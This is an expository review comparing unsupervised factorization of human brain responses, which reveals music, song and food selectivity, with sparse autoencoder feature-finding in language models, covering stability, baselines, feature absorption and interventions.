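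Factorization is a stricter test because it looks for response profiles that many units share. When Marvi and colleagues applied it to an untrained AlexNet, the components appeared to follow low-level visual features. In trained networks, they found components for faces, scenes, words and various animals. None of the five consistent components in the ventral pathway was for animals, and the networks' animal components may come from the many animal categories in ImageNet. The researchers also judged that the network components mainly reflected visual similarity, whereas the food component in cortex groups foods that look nothing alike.

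Training on a category may favor separate processing for it. According to *A tale of two lexica*, Dobs and colleagues trained two copies of one network in 2022, one to recognize faces and the other to recognize objects. Each copy did worse on the task it had not learned than the copy trained for that task. The best features for one task are evidently not the best for the other, which is a computational reason to process faces and objects separately. Whether this reasoning applies to food depends on how much the features that distinguish foods also help to recognize other objects.

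More recent work has tested how closely selectivity in networks resembles selectivity in humans. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in things such as electrical sockets, and found human-like signs of it in networks trained to recognize both faces and objects. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained only to reproduce the responses of particular cortical areas. The network fitted to the fusiform face area identified faces better than those fitted to other areas. But Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, report that network and human selectivity differ in consistent ways, so a face unit in a network can't be assumed to model the face component in cortex.

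The evidence for shared axes in sound includes audio networks, and *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks* reported units that respond more to music than to other sounds. The modulation-matched sounds could help test whether these units resemble component 6. If they do, they should respond much less to the matched version of a piece of music than to the piece itself.

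## What the cases share, and whether components are neural populations

Researchers have now factorized human brain responses with different signals, stimuli and algorithms. The table compares the main cases.

| | Speech and music | Song | Ventral pathway, including food | Lateral and dorsal pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | fMRI, 10 people | Surface electrodes, 15 patients | fMRI, 8 people | fMRI, 4 of the same 8 people |
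| Stimuli | 165 sounds | The same 165 sounds | 5,445 or 10,000 photographs per person | 10,000 photographs per person |
| Constraint | Non-Gaussian weights | Non-negative, sparse and smooth responses | Non-negative, with priors that favor small values | Same as for the ventral pathway |
| Components fitted | 6 | 15 | 20 per person | 20 per person in each pathway |
| Components kept | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 lateral, 2 dorsal |
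| Fit | Over 80% of explainable variance | Best predictions with about 15 components | About 50% of replicable variance in new people, with 5 components | Close to the most any linear method could explain, with all 20 components |
| Strongest independent test | Much weaker responses to modulation-matched speech and music | Seven song-selective electrodes | No preference for food cut out of its surroundings | None beyond ratings of the same photographs |

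### Known selectivities as controls

Each factorization recovered something known along with something new. The sound study found the known map of sound frequency and selectivity for speech, and also found selectivity for music, which was new. The electrode study found selectivity for speech and music again, and the new finding was selectivity for song. Khosla and colleagues treated their components for faces, places, bodies and words as positive controls and concentrated on the new component, for food.

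These controls show that the algorithms can find real selectivity, but most of the controls are easy cases, because populations such as the face neurons seem to occupy some voxels almost exclusively.

The high-frequency sound component is a harder test because it is about as diluted in its best voxels as the music component. Its map still agreed with one measured independently using pure tones. This is some evidence that the method can locate a diluted population, although the estimate of dilution comes from the factorization. The food study has no comparable control. Researchers could create one by mixing the responses of nearly pure face voxels with those of other voxels in known proportions, then checking whether the algorithm recovers the original face profile.

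Good controls alone would not show that every component is a neural population. That conclusion also requires that responses add linearly within each voxel, that the algorithm's constraint fits the anatomy, that the stimuli cover what the neurons respond to, that the number of components is right, and that agreement between participants shows which components are real.

### Whether voxel responses add linearly

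A distorted signal could create a component that matches no neurons. Suppose a recording site contains equal numbers of speech and music neurons, and singing fully drives both. Their combined activity is 0.5 for speech, 0.5 for instrumental music and 1 for singing. If the signal grew with the square of this activity, we would measure 0.25, 0.25 and 1. The response to singing would be twice the sum of the other two, and a linear factorization might add a song component to account for the excess. If the signal leveled off at high activity, the response to singing would be smaller than the sum.

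This is unlikely to explain the actual song component. Electrodes and fMRI both showed a larger response to sung music than to speech and instrumental music combined, so the same distortion would have to affect both voltages and blood flow. In addition, small departures from linearity should distort profiles only slightly, rather than produce an almost all-or-nothing response to music.

Linearity is probably the safest of the five assumptions. But even if it holds exactly, a component could partly reflect signals arriving from neurons elsewhere, because fMRI follows a region's input more closely than its spikes.

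### Whether the constraint fits the anatomy

Each constraint is an assumption about how neurons are arranged. Independence means that the number of music neurons in a voxel doesn't help predict the number of pitch neurons. This can't be exactly true, because more of one population leaves less room for the others. If N populations filled every voxel and their shares varied equally, the average correlation between their shares would be −1/(N − 1), or −0.2 for six populations. Blood vessels have the opposite effect, because voxels with stronger signals tend to have larger weights on all components. The sound study's second algorithm allowed correlated weights and gave nearly the same result, so these violations of independence were probably mild in that study.

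They may be more serious for food. Khosla and colleagues mapped how strongly each voxel responded to color saturation in pictures without food. This map correlated with the food weights at about 0.4 on average, more than with the weights of any other component. The food weights were also spread over more voxels than those of any other component except bodies. Food neurons therefore seem to overlap with color-sensitive neurons, and relatively few voxels seem to contain only food neurons, which makes the response profile of food neurons hard to determine.

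In *Decoding the Encoding of Functional Brain Networks* (2016), Xie, Douglas and colleagues compared constraints directly using 304 scans from 51 people. They factorized each scan into 20 or 50 networks, then used the networks' activity at each moment to predict whether the person was watching a video, listening to an audio cue or resting. One sparse-coding algorithm, which limits how much each voxel can contribute across networks, predicted this better than four versions of ICA (p < 0.001). The NMF algorithms did worst.

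The comparison shows that the choice of constraint matters in real scans, but it is not strong evidence against the food analysis. Xie and colleagues factorized activity over time, which includes real decreases below baseline that NMF cannot represent, and they did not use the Bayesian version of NMF. Better predictions also don't prove that a network corresponds to anything in the brain.

Khosla and colleagues switched from ICA to NMF after ICA gave them components that were hard to interpret. They had good biological reasons for the switch, but the interpretability of their NMF components is weaker evidence for NMF than it would be if they had chosen the method beforehand.

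### Whether the stimuli cover what the neurons respond to

The stimulus set limits which kinds of selectivity an analysis can find. In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) used photographs of objects and excluded other kinds of image, such as text. Regions selective for faces and bodies stood out clearly in their analysis, but regions selective for text mostly did not. A factorization of those responses might well have missed word selectivity, even though it exists.

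Khosla and colleagues doubt that their photographs overrepresent the five categories they found, because most people spend at least an hour a day on activities that prominently involve those categories. This argument is about how common the categories are and doesn't address what appears alongside them. If food nearly always comes with plates and tables in daily life too, a realistic collection of photographs will have the same problem.

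The task could also affect the components. In *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025) point out that everyone in the Natural Scenes Dataset did the same task, and they see no reason to assume that the components' responses would stay the same during another. They cite experiments in which attending to different properties of a picture changed the responses of visual cortex. One could test this by having the same participants look for food in one session and for people in another. If the components are populations of neurons, their responses might change with the task, but their voxel weights should stay about the same.

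### Whether there is a right number of components

With too few components, an algorithm has to merge populations, and with too many it may split one population into several. The fMRI music component may be an example of merging, since the electrode study found separate components for music and song.

In vision, there may be no right number. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, measured how many dimensions of the responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset are reliable. Here a dimension is a weighted combination of voxels, at right angles to all the others. They found the dimensions using one set of pictures and measured their variance using another, in a way that makes pure noise average out to zero. The variance of the kth dimension fell roughly as

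k^(−1.6)

and this pattern continued over nearly four orders of magnitude, into the thousands of dimensions. When the researchers shuffled the picture labels, the signal disappeared. They conclude that any estimate of the number of dimensions probably reflects the size of the dataset rather than a property of the brain, and that stopping at a small number always loses information about the pictures.

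The first few dimensions still account for most of the variance. If the formula held exactly from the first dimension to the ten-thousandth, the first five would contain 74% of the variance and the first 20 would contain 88%. Five components can therefore describe much of the response while leaving out thousands of smaller dimensions. But those smaller dimensions could matter a great deal, because telling one face from another may depend on differences that are tiny compared with the difference between a face and a landscape.

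Marvi and colleagues got similar results with 10 to 30 components, which suggests that the visual components they kept don't depend much on the number chosen.

### What the consistency filter discards

Khosla and colleagues fitted 20 components per person and kept the five that matched best across people. This removes noise but can also remove real populations.

One reason is measurement error. If two people have exactly the same population, the expected correlation between their measured profiles is only

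√(reliability in person 1 × reliability in person 2)

where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same profile. If reliability is 0.45 in both people, the profiles will correlate at about 0.45 and the component will miss the cutoff of 0.5. The filter therefore favors populations that produce a strong fMRI signal as well as those that everyone shares.

It can also miss shared responses when the algorithm divides them differently from person to person. Suppose one person's component is an equal blend of five uncorrelated profiles that are separate components in someone else. The blend correlates with each of the five at 1/√5, or about 0.45, so it has no acceptable match, even though those five components together reproduce it perfectly.

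Gauthaman and colleagues found that people do share far more than five dimensions. They used some of the pictures that everyone had seen to rotate one person's responses into the best match with another's, then tested the match on other pictures. For each dimension they computed

r_k = Σ_k(X,Y) / √(Σ_k(X,X) · Σ_k(Y,Y))

where Σ_k(X,Y) is the kth dimension's covariance between the two people, and the other two terms are its reliable variance within each person. The match remained substantial over about two orders of magnitude, which was as far as the 766 shared pictures allowed. When the researchers matched voxels only by their location in the brain, they could detect about ten shared dimensions.

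This doesn't show that the 15 discarded components in each person were real, because the rotation can combine responses in any way that improves the match. One could test this by predicting each discarded component in one person from all 20 components in another, using new pictures. Accurate prediction would mean that the filter had discarded shared information. If the prediction was poor, the component might be noise or a response peculiar to that person, and repeated measurements could distinguish the two.

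Agreement between people also does not prove that a component is a single neural population, because the same mix of food-selective and table-selective neurons could appear in all eight people.

### Categories or continuous dimensions

The main rival view is that visual cortex encodes many continuous properties, and that categories are a convenient summary of them. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues showed that the pattern of activity across ventral temporal cortex reveals which category a person is looking at, even when the voxels that respond most to that category are excluded. In 2012, Huth and colleagues used the objects and actions in movies to map continuous dimensions of meaning across the cortex. Gauthaman and colleagues group Huth's study with the food study because both reduce brain activity to a few interpretable dimensions.

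Contier and colleagues compared categories and dimensions directly. Their dimensions came from 4.7 million judgments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. A model of these judgments gave each object a score on 66 dimensions, such as how round, animal-related or food-related it is. The researchers used a neural network to extend the scores to individual photographs, then tried to predict the fMRI responses of three people who had each seen 8,740 pictures of 720 kinds of object.

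For a fair comparison, they chose the most relevant dimension for each of 52 categories. Some categories shared a dimension, which left 30. They then calculated what each model adds to the other:

unique contribution of dimensions = R²(both models) − R²(categories alone)

R² is the share of variance that a model predicts in new data, corrected for noise. In higher-level visual cortex, the median was 19% for variance that both models explained, 10% for variance that only the dimensions explained, and 2% for variance that only the categories explained.

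The dimensions clearly predict better, but part of their advantage may come from how the researchers built the two models. Most category labels recorded only whether an object belonged to a category, while the dimension scores varied from picture to picture. A category model that included how prominent the food was in each picture might have done better.

The two approaches also have similarities. The model that produces the dimensions is sparse and non-negative, much like the factorization that produces the food component, and several of its dimensions are essentially graded categories. One dimension is related to food, and the voxels that respond to it lie beside the fusiform gyrus, close to where the food component has its largest weights. A component's response profile is also continuous, because its values can be any non-negative number.

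Contier and colleagues see category-selective regions as a special case in which only a few dimensions affect a voxel's response. They used this idea to search for new regions and found two candidates in all three people. One, in front of the fusiform face area, seemed to prefer animal faces, and the other, in the orbitofrontal cortex, seemed to prefer sweet food. So an analysis based on continuous dimensions also pointed to regions that seem nearly category-selective.

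Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues go further and argue that visual cortex represents whatever matters for behavior such as social interaction or handling objects. They looked at a face-selective region's responses to 720 kinds of object. When they averaged the responses to nine kinds of face and to nine kinds of object, faces produced a much larger response, as usual. But when they ranked all 720 by response, the responses declined gradually, with no clear boundary between faces and everything else. The top ten included animals and body parts as well as faces.

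We would expect gradual responses in a region that contains several populations, so this plot doesn't count strongly against a face-selective population. In the sound study, the responses of music-selective voxels also declined gradually, while the music component was close to all-or-nothing. A more serious objection is that the food component shows no sharp boundary, even after unmixing. But some photographs show a whole table of food and others a half-hidden sandwich, so even neurons that respond only to food could give graded responses. Pictures of single objects at the same size would better test whether there is a boundary.

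Most of these findings are compatible with sparse components, because thousands of small dimensions can exist alongside a few large populations. Marvi and colleagues also found that even a crude summary, which records only whether two photographs have the same top component, resembled people's judgments of which photographs are similar. The resemblance was strongest for the ventral pathway.

The views do conflict over whether neurons form separate groups. Suppose that neurons in a region respond (t, 1 − t) to faces and bodies, with t spread evenly from 0 to 1. Every voxel is then a non-negative sum of the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1), so NMF can fit the data perfectly with a pure face component and a pure body component, even though almost no neuron has either profile. The components describe the two ends of a continuum, and we cannot tell from the fit that there are no separate populations.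 The analysis by Gauthaman and colleagues cannot settle this either, because it allows any rotation and so does not take into account which responses belong to individual neurons.

### Evidence from stimulation and lesions

Recordings show what activates a region, but not whether perception depends on it. The evidence that it does is strongest for faces. Khosla and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Schalk and colleagues electrically stimulated a patient's face-selective cortex, and the patient saw illusory faces. They also cite a 2009 study by Pitcher and colleagues, in which disrupting face-, body- and object-selective regions with magnetic pulses affected perception of each region's own category.

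Lesions are harder to interpret. Some people lose the ability to recognize faces after brain damage, but Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues note that careful testing usually shows they have trouble with other things too. They make a similar criticism of stimulation studies, which usually test only a few categories. A study that compares only faces, bodies and chairs cannot show that a region is unimportant for recognizing animals or food.

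Neurologists have long described pure word deafness, in which people with temporal lobe damage can no longer understand speech but still recognize many other sounds. For music, Norman-Haignere and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Peretz and colleagues of patients with selective problems in music perception after focal lesions. Both findings are consistent with the components, but a lesion in the most music-selective voxels would also damage the other neural populations in them. Lesion evidence can therefore show that a region matters for music, but not that the music component matches a particular set of neurons.

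There seems to be no comparable evidence for food. The closest case is the patient with cortical color blindness who mistook an omelette for meat, but that mistake shows how much food recognition relies on color. Magnetic pulses do not easily reach the underside of the brain, where the food patches lie, so electrodes in surgical patients are a more realistic option. Researchers could stimulate a food-selective site while the patient looks at a neutral object, and ask whether the object starts to look like food. They would also need to stimulate nearby color- and face-selective sites for comparison.

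### Recordings that could decide

For faces, recordings from single neurons exist. An earlier version of *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues, 2024) notes that the first recordings in the corresponding part of monkey cortex found cells that responded most to faces, bodies or hands. Early recordings from the surface of the human brain found responses specific to faces and to strings of letters. The music and song electrodes provide similar evidence for sound, though each electrode pools the activity of many neurons.

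To test whether a component is a neural population, researchers would need to record many neurons in tissue where the component has a high weight, using the same stimuli. For the faces and bodies in the example above, they could estimate t for each recorded neuron. Two separate groups of values, near 0 and 1, would support two populations, while an even spread would support a continuum, though voxel responses could look the same in both cases.

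The food component is more selective than its top voxels, supposedly because the voxels mix food neurons with others. If so, some neurons in those voxels should be at least as selective as the component, after correcting for noise in their responses. If researchers recorded hundreds of neurons there and found none more selective than the voxels, the extra selectivity would probably be an artifact of the factorization. A recording of only a few dozen neurons could easily miss a small population, so a negative result would be convincing only if the recording sampled the tissue broadly.

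## What the brain cases suggest for finding features in artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks also have to unmix what they record, because of superposition. They often use sparse autoencoders, whose central equation is nearly the same as that of voxel decomposition. Most of the tests that strengthened or weakened the case for the brain components also have a close counterpart for autoencoder features.

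### The two factorizations side by side

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activity of one layer of a network. In a language model, each input is a token (a word or part of a word) in its context, and it produces a list of activations x, one for each unit in the layer. The autoencoder turns x into a list of feature activations z, then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

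x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets negative values to zero, so no feature activation is negative. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, which is how much the feature contributes to each unit. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which training minimizes:

loss = mean(‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty like the one in the electrode study of song. TopK autoencoders keep the k largest feature activations for each input and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty.

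If we stack the activations for all inputs as the rows of a matrix X and leave out the constant b_dec, the model becomes X ≈ Z W_decᵀ. This has the same form as D ≈ RW.

| Voxel decomposition | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Stimulus | Input |
| Voxel | Unit |
| Response profile | A feature's activations over all inputs |
| Voxel weights | Decoder direction |

In 2015, Norman-Haignere and colleagues described their second algorithm, which uses a Gamma prior, as "closely related to sparse coding". Sparse coding describes each data point with a few elements from a learned dictionary. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), neuroscientists developed it to explain how brains might represent information, and autoencoders are a modern way to solve the same problem for network activations.

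The sound study put its prior on the voxel weights, whereas an autoencoder makes the feature activations sparse. A neural population could therefore respond to nearly every sound and still fit the study's prior, as long as its neurons clustered in some voxels. Four of the six components responded substantially to every category of sound. An autoencoder's L1 penalty would penalize such a feature on every input. The electrode study, which penalized the activations, is more similar to an autoencoder, and so is the food study, which had priors on both matrices.

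### Where the analogy fails

The two methods differ greatly in scale. Khosla and colleagues fitted 20 components to thousands of voxels, whereas Korznikov and colleagues fitted 73,728 features to a layer of 2,304 units in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

With more features than units, the least-squares formula for a component's response to new sounds no longer works, because the matrix WWᵀ has no inverse. Infinitely many sets of feature activations would rebuild the same activity, and sparsity is the only criterion for choosing between them. Older dictionary methods search for the best set separately for each input, which is too slow for a modern language model. An autoencoder's encoder computes a set in a single step, but that set may not be the best.

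Units in a network also mix features for a different reason than voxels do. The mixing comes from training, not from the measurement, so researchers have no finer recording to turn to when two factorizations of a network disagree.

Features found in a language model also lack the kind of anatomical evidence that supported the sound components, because the units in a layer have no layout comparable to a map of the cortex.

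Artificial networks also have some advantages over brains for finding features. Their activations contain no scanner noise, and there is more data. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, while the fMRI study of hearing used 165 sounds. Researchers can also change a network's activity directly and see how its output changes. In human brains, they can do this only crudely and in few people.

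### Agreement across runs and algorithms

Khosla and colleagues ran their factorization 50 times for each person and discarded components that did not recur. Researchers do the same with autoencoders by training several on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and counting the features that recur.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for the language models Llama 3 8B and Pythia 160M. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used Pythia 70M and trained three autoencoders for each of three values of k.

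| Language model | Features | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Share of features matched in a second run | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Share of features matched in a second run | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance that a feature recurs in another run | About 75% |
| Pythia 70M, k = 64 | 8,192 | Share of features matched in both other runs | 64% |
| Pythia 70M, k = 128 | 8,192 | Share of features matched in both other runs | 56% |
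| Pythia 70M, k = 256 | 8,192 | Share of features matched in both other runs | 3.4% |

All three studies counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so 0.7 is far above chance, but about half of each direction's squared length can still be perpendicular to the other direction. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match, which makes their criterion somewhat stricter.

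They found that overlap falls as the number of features or the value of k increases, and rises with longer training. The collapse at k = 256 is probably an extreme case, because the layer has only 512 units and allowing 256 active features hardly constrains the solution. Most of the features were also nearly inactive, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable.

These results look poor compared with the sound study, where two different algorithms found nearly the same six components. Much of the difference may come from how many there are to find, since six well-separated profiles are far easier to find twice than 131,000 features. The food study is a fairer comparison. Khosla and colleagues kept only five of each person's 20 components, although they required agreement between people and not just between runs.

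Gerasimov and colleagues found that most GPT-2 features recur in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable features don't reappear individually, but together they occupy much the same subspace in every run, so they are not pure noise. This resembles the earlier example of music and pitch neurons, where several pairs of profiles fitted the voxels equally well and all lay in the same plane. In both cases, the data determine the subspace but not the individual directions within it.

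Lim and colleagues can predict from a single run which features are stable. Features with many close neighbors in the dictionary were more stable, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to recur most often. Given a random stable feature and a random unstable one, this crowding measure alone ranks the stable one higher about 82% of the time, and six simple statistics together raise this to 87%.

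A feature can be stable and still be wrong, just as the same assumption could have distorted the music component in every group of listeners. To check features against a known answer, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a variant called BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. Comparing these two would have revealed the problem, but the other two types also recovered almost nothing, so a researcher who compared only the three that failed could easily be misled if their features agreed.

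### Rebalanced data

The food component still appeared when Khosla and colleagues balanced the categories in their photographs. The artificial data allow a similar comparison, because Korznikov and colleagues made a second version in which the most common direction appears up to about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. This is closer to what researchers see in language models. TopK recovered 43% of the directions in this version, down from 99.9%. The other three types recovered 7–9%, almost all of them very common directions, while every type explained about 71% of the variance.

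How often something appears therefore strongly affects whether an autoencoder finds it. Real features in GPT-2 show a similar pattern, with stable features active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. An autoencoder's failure to find a feature is weak evidence that the network lacks it, just as the missing tool and animal components were weak evidence that cortex has no selective responses to those categories. A direct counterpart to the food test would be to retrain an autoencoder on text in which a topic is much rarer or much more common, and see whether it still finds the feature for that topic.

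### Other networks as new subjects

Training with a new seed is like rerunning the factorization on the same person, and looking for the same features in another network is like scanning a new person. According to Lim and colleagues, Lan and colleagues (2024) reported that autoencoder feature spaces recur across language models, especially in the middle layers, and Son and colleagues (2025) reported that models of different sizes share representations. But Lim and colleagues also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who corrected standard similarity measures for chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence between networks disappeared, and only agreement about which inputs are close neighbors remained.

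This kind of correction matters because the best match among tens of thousands of features will often look good by chance. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) uses a sensible control. It selects between 184 and 190 features from each of three multimodal models that align with fMRI responses, and compares these sets with 30 random sets of the same size when matching features across models.

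Even features that match convincingly across language models could be mixtures, because models trained on similar text could learn the same mixed features. The food study left the same problem unsolved, since people who saw similar photographs could share a response to a mixture of food and its usual surroundings.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Norman-Haignere and McDermott used synthetic sounds to test whether speech and music neurons respond to more than simple acoustic properties. The nearest equivalent test for an autoencoder is to remove what the network learned while keeping the network's simpler statistics, then check whether the features look any worse.

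In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They trained autoencoders on both versions, had a language model describe each feature, and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the feature would be active. In the largest, 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control in which the same word received a new random code each time it appeared scored close to chance.

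Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks covered a wider range. A random network still preserves information about which word it received, so it can have single-word features that are easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing. Marvi and colleagues found something similar in vision, where the components of an untrained network followed low-level visual features. A feature that is easy to label is therefore poor evidence of learning, but the kind of label may be informative. The result has exceptions. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably worse, and other researchers found a clear difference in networks trained on chess.

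Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder. In one baseline they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They report that these baselines nearly match normal autoencoders on feature interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on predicting a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from a single feature (0.69 compared with 0.72).

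This is a serious problem for the scores, but the third baseline is less random than it sounds. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was originally perpendicular to it. Two random directions in Gemma's layer would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still change these features substantially. With fixed decoder directions, explained variance was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for normal training and 0.79 for the looser baseline. The fixed directions still predicted concepts as well as trained ones in some settings, probably because a few of 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance. The researchers describe their results as a critique of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not a verdict against autoencoders.

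### The lesson of the food component

Researchers usually label an autoencoder feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, much as Khosla and colleagues labeled the food component. In Korznikov and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads up to 15 of these inputs and writes a description of the feature. Another copy of the model then reads 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and uses the description to predict which ones do.

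The label "food" would probably have passed a test like this easily, as it passed the many controls in the food study. It failed when Fang and colleagues cut the food out of its surroundings. Nearly all the earlier tests had shown food in those surroundings, so they could not have revealed the problem.

Test passages for autoencoder features usually come from the same kind of text as the training data, so they have the same weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the data can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The L1 penalty can also merge features that the data would allow one to separate.

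Suppose a network represents food along one direction and tables along another, so that a picture of food on a table produces the activity (1, 1). An autoencoder with a separate feature for each has two activations of 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activity with an activation of 1.41. Suppose also that 1% of the pictures show food alone, with activity (1, 0), and the rest show food on a table. With separate food and table features, the average penalty is 1.99. With the combined feature and a food feature, the average penalty is 1.41 and the reconstruction is still perfect, so this second solution has the lower loss.

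In that solution, every picture that activates the combined feature contains food, so one might label it "food". But it doesn't respond to pictures of food alone, because the other feature responds to those instead. Researchers have found a similar effect in language models, which they call feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose describe a general feature for words that start with L, which may fail to respond to "lion" because a more specific feature responds instead. The priors in the food study also favor small values, so a similar effect could have contributed to Fang and colleagues' result, but no one has shown that it did.

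Researchers can check a feature's label by testing the feature on inputs that separate the things the label might refer to. One feature that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two runs had the description "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicted its activity well (0.865). To test it the way Fang and colleagues tested food, one would show the network abbreviated country names outside citations, citations without country names, and other abbreviations for comparison. Fang and colleagues had to scan six people, but the same kind of test takes minutes with a language model, so it is worth running for any feature that matters to a conclusion.

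### Interventions as independent evidence

A network has no second signal like the electrode recordings, but researchers can test whether a feature affects what the network does. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructed activity in GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones were less active. Removing the stable features still worsened prediction much more. This supports the idea that features found in every run reflect something the network relies on, and comparing runs alone could not have provided this evidence.

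More specific interventions test whether a feature has the meaning its label suggests. In one benchmark, researchers replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" in the sentence "Paris is in France" with those for "Tokyo". They then check whether the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. Normal autoencoders scored about 0.72, and the baseline that stayed near its random starting point scored 0.73. With completely fixed decoder directions, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training the decoder directions therefore helps, but random directions still score surprisingly well. One reason may be that the benchmark uses labeled examples to choose which features to swap, so the chosen features can work in combination even if each means little individually. A successful intervention is convincing evidence for a feature's label only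 if random directions of the same size, chosen in the same way, do not also succeed.

### Sparse autoencoders fitted to brain responses

In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) brought the method back to the brain by training sparse autoencoders on fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset, one brain region at a time. They compared the autoencoders with older factorizations. They also used a model to predict responses to about 120,000 photographs that no one had seen in the scanner, and added these predictions to the roughly 10,000 measured responses per person.

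Each pattern was compared with a list of about 1,300 descriptions, written with help from language and vision models, by counting how many of the photographs with the highest activations fitted each description. The table shows how many descriptions matched at least one pattern with a score above 0.5, averaged over eight people.

| Method | Measured responses only | With predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
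| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| Principal component analysis | 20 | 78 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 19 | 61 |
| Independent component analysis | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |

An autoencoder produces many patterns, so it has many chances to match a description. That can't fully explain its matches, because the about 40,000 single voxels per person matched fewer than half as many descriptions. The autoencoder patterns were also more compact on the cortex, although the algorithm had no information about position. Similar anatomical evidence supported the sound components.

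The gains from predicted responses are harder to interpret. The predictions come from a model that takes the photographs as input, so some of the structure in the predictions may come from the model and not the brain. The final scores also average over measured and predicted responses, and the predicted ones lack scanner noise.

Wasserman and colleagues report patterns for surfing, soccer and toothbrushing in a region known to respond to bodies, and for stone architecture in a region known to respond to scenes. In the body region, 61% of the descriptions were consistent across all eight people, but in three of the nine regions, agreement across all eight was not significantly better than chance. The surfing pattern is in much the same position as the food component was in 2022. Photographs of surfers nearly always include waves, a board and a person in a particular pose, and any of these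 could drive the response. The researchers acknowledge that confirming new findings will take targeted experiments.

Other studies train the autoencoder on an artificial vision network and then compare its features with voxels. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assigned each voxel the feature with the most similar responses and found similarities of up to 0.76. That figure is the maximum over many pairs, so it is a poor guide to how well a typical voxel matches. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) reports that another method, based on visual prototypes, predicts fMRI responses better than autoencoder features from the vision network DINOv3. The autoencoder roughly captured one scene region's preference for outdoor scenes, but its top features for other regions looked less coherent. Autoencoder features therefore aren't necessarily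 the best description of what a brain region responds to, even when they come from a capable network.

### The case for and against the transfer

Supporters can point to a long record of success in neuroscience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that in the 1990s, researchers applied sparse coding to natural images and found that the learned elements resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex, even though the algorithm had no recordings from those cells. Marvi and colleagues add that neurons fire sparsely, so a sparse factorization should suit them. They also found face, scene and word components in trained networks, which supports using the method on artificial networks as well as brains.

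*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) also gives mathematical conditions under which sparse coding recovers the true variables behind a network's activity, apart from their order and scale. The activity must be a linear mixture of those variables, and few enough of them must be active at once. The paper also notes that finding the best sparse solution is computationally hard and that an algorithm can settle on one of many others.

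Doubters think these conditions fail in practice, or that algorithms don't find the right solution even when the conditions hold. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data to meet the conditions, and three of four types of autoencoder still failed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the model uses. They suspect that features divide into finer features without end, which is close to Gauthaman and colleagues' view that visual cortex has no right number of dimensions.

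Factorization without labels found music, song and food responses that researchers had missed or rejected, and later experiments confirmed that each reflected something real. But these were a few large responses, shared by many voxels and usually by many people, and each took years of further experiments to interpret. The brain cases therefore seem to support a narrower claim than either side makes: if autoencoders work similarly, their most stable and influential features are the most likely to correspond to something in the network. The brain cases offer little evidence that this is true of the tens of thousands of rarer features, which almost no one will test individually.
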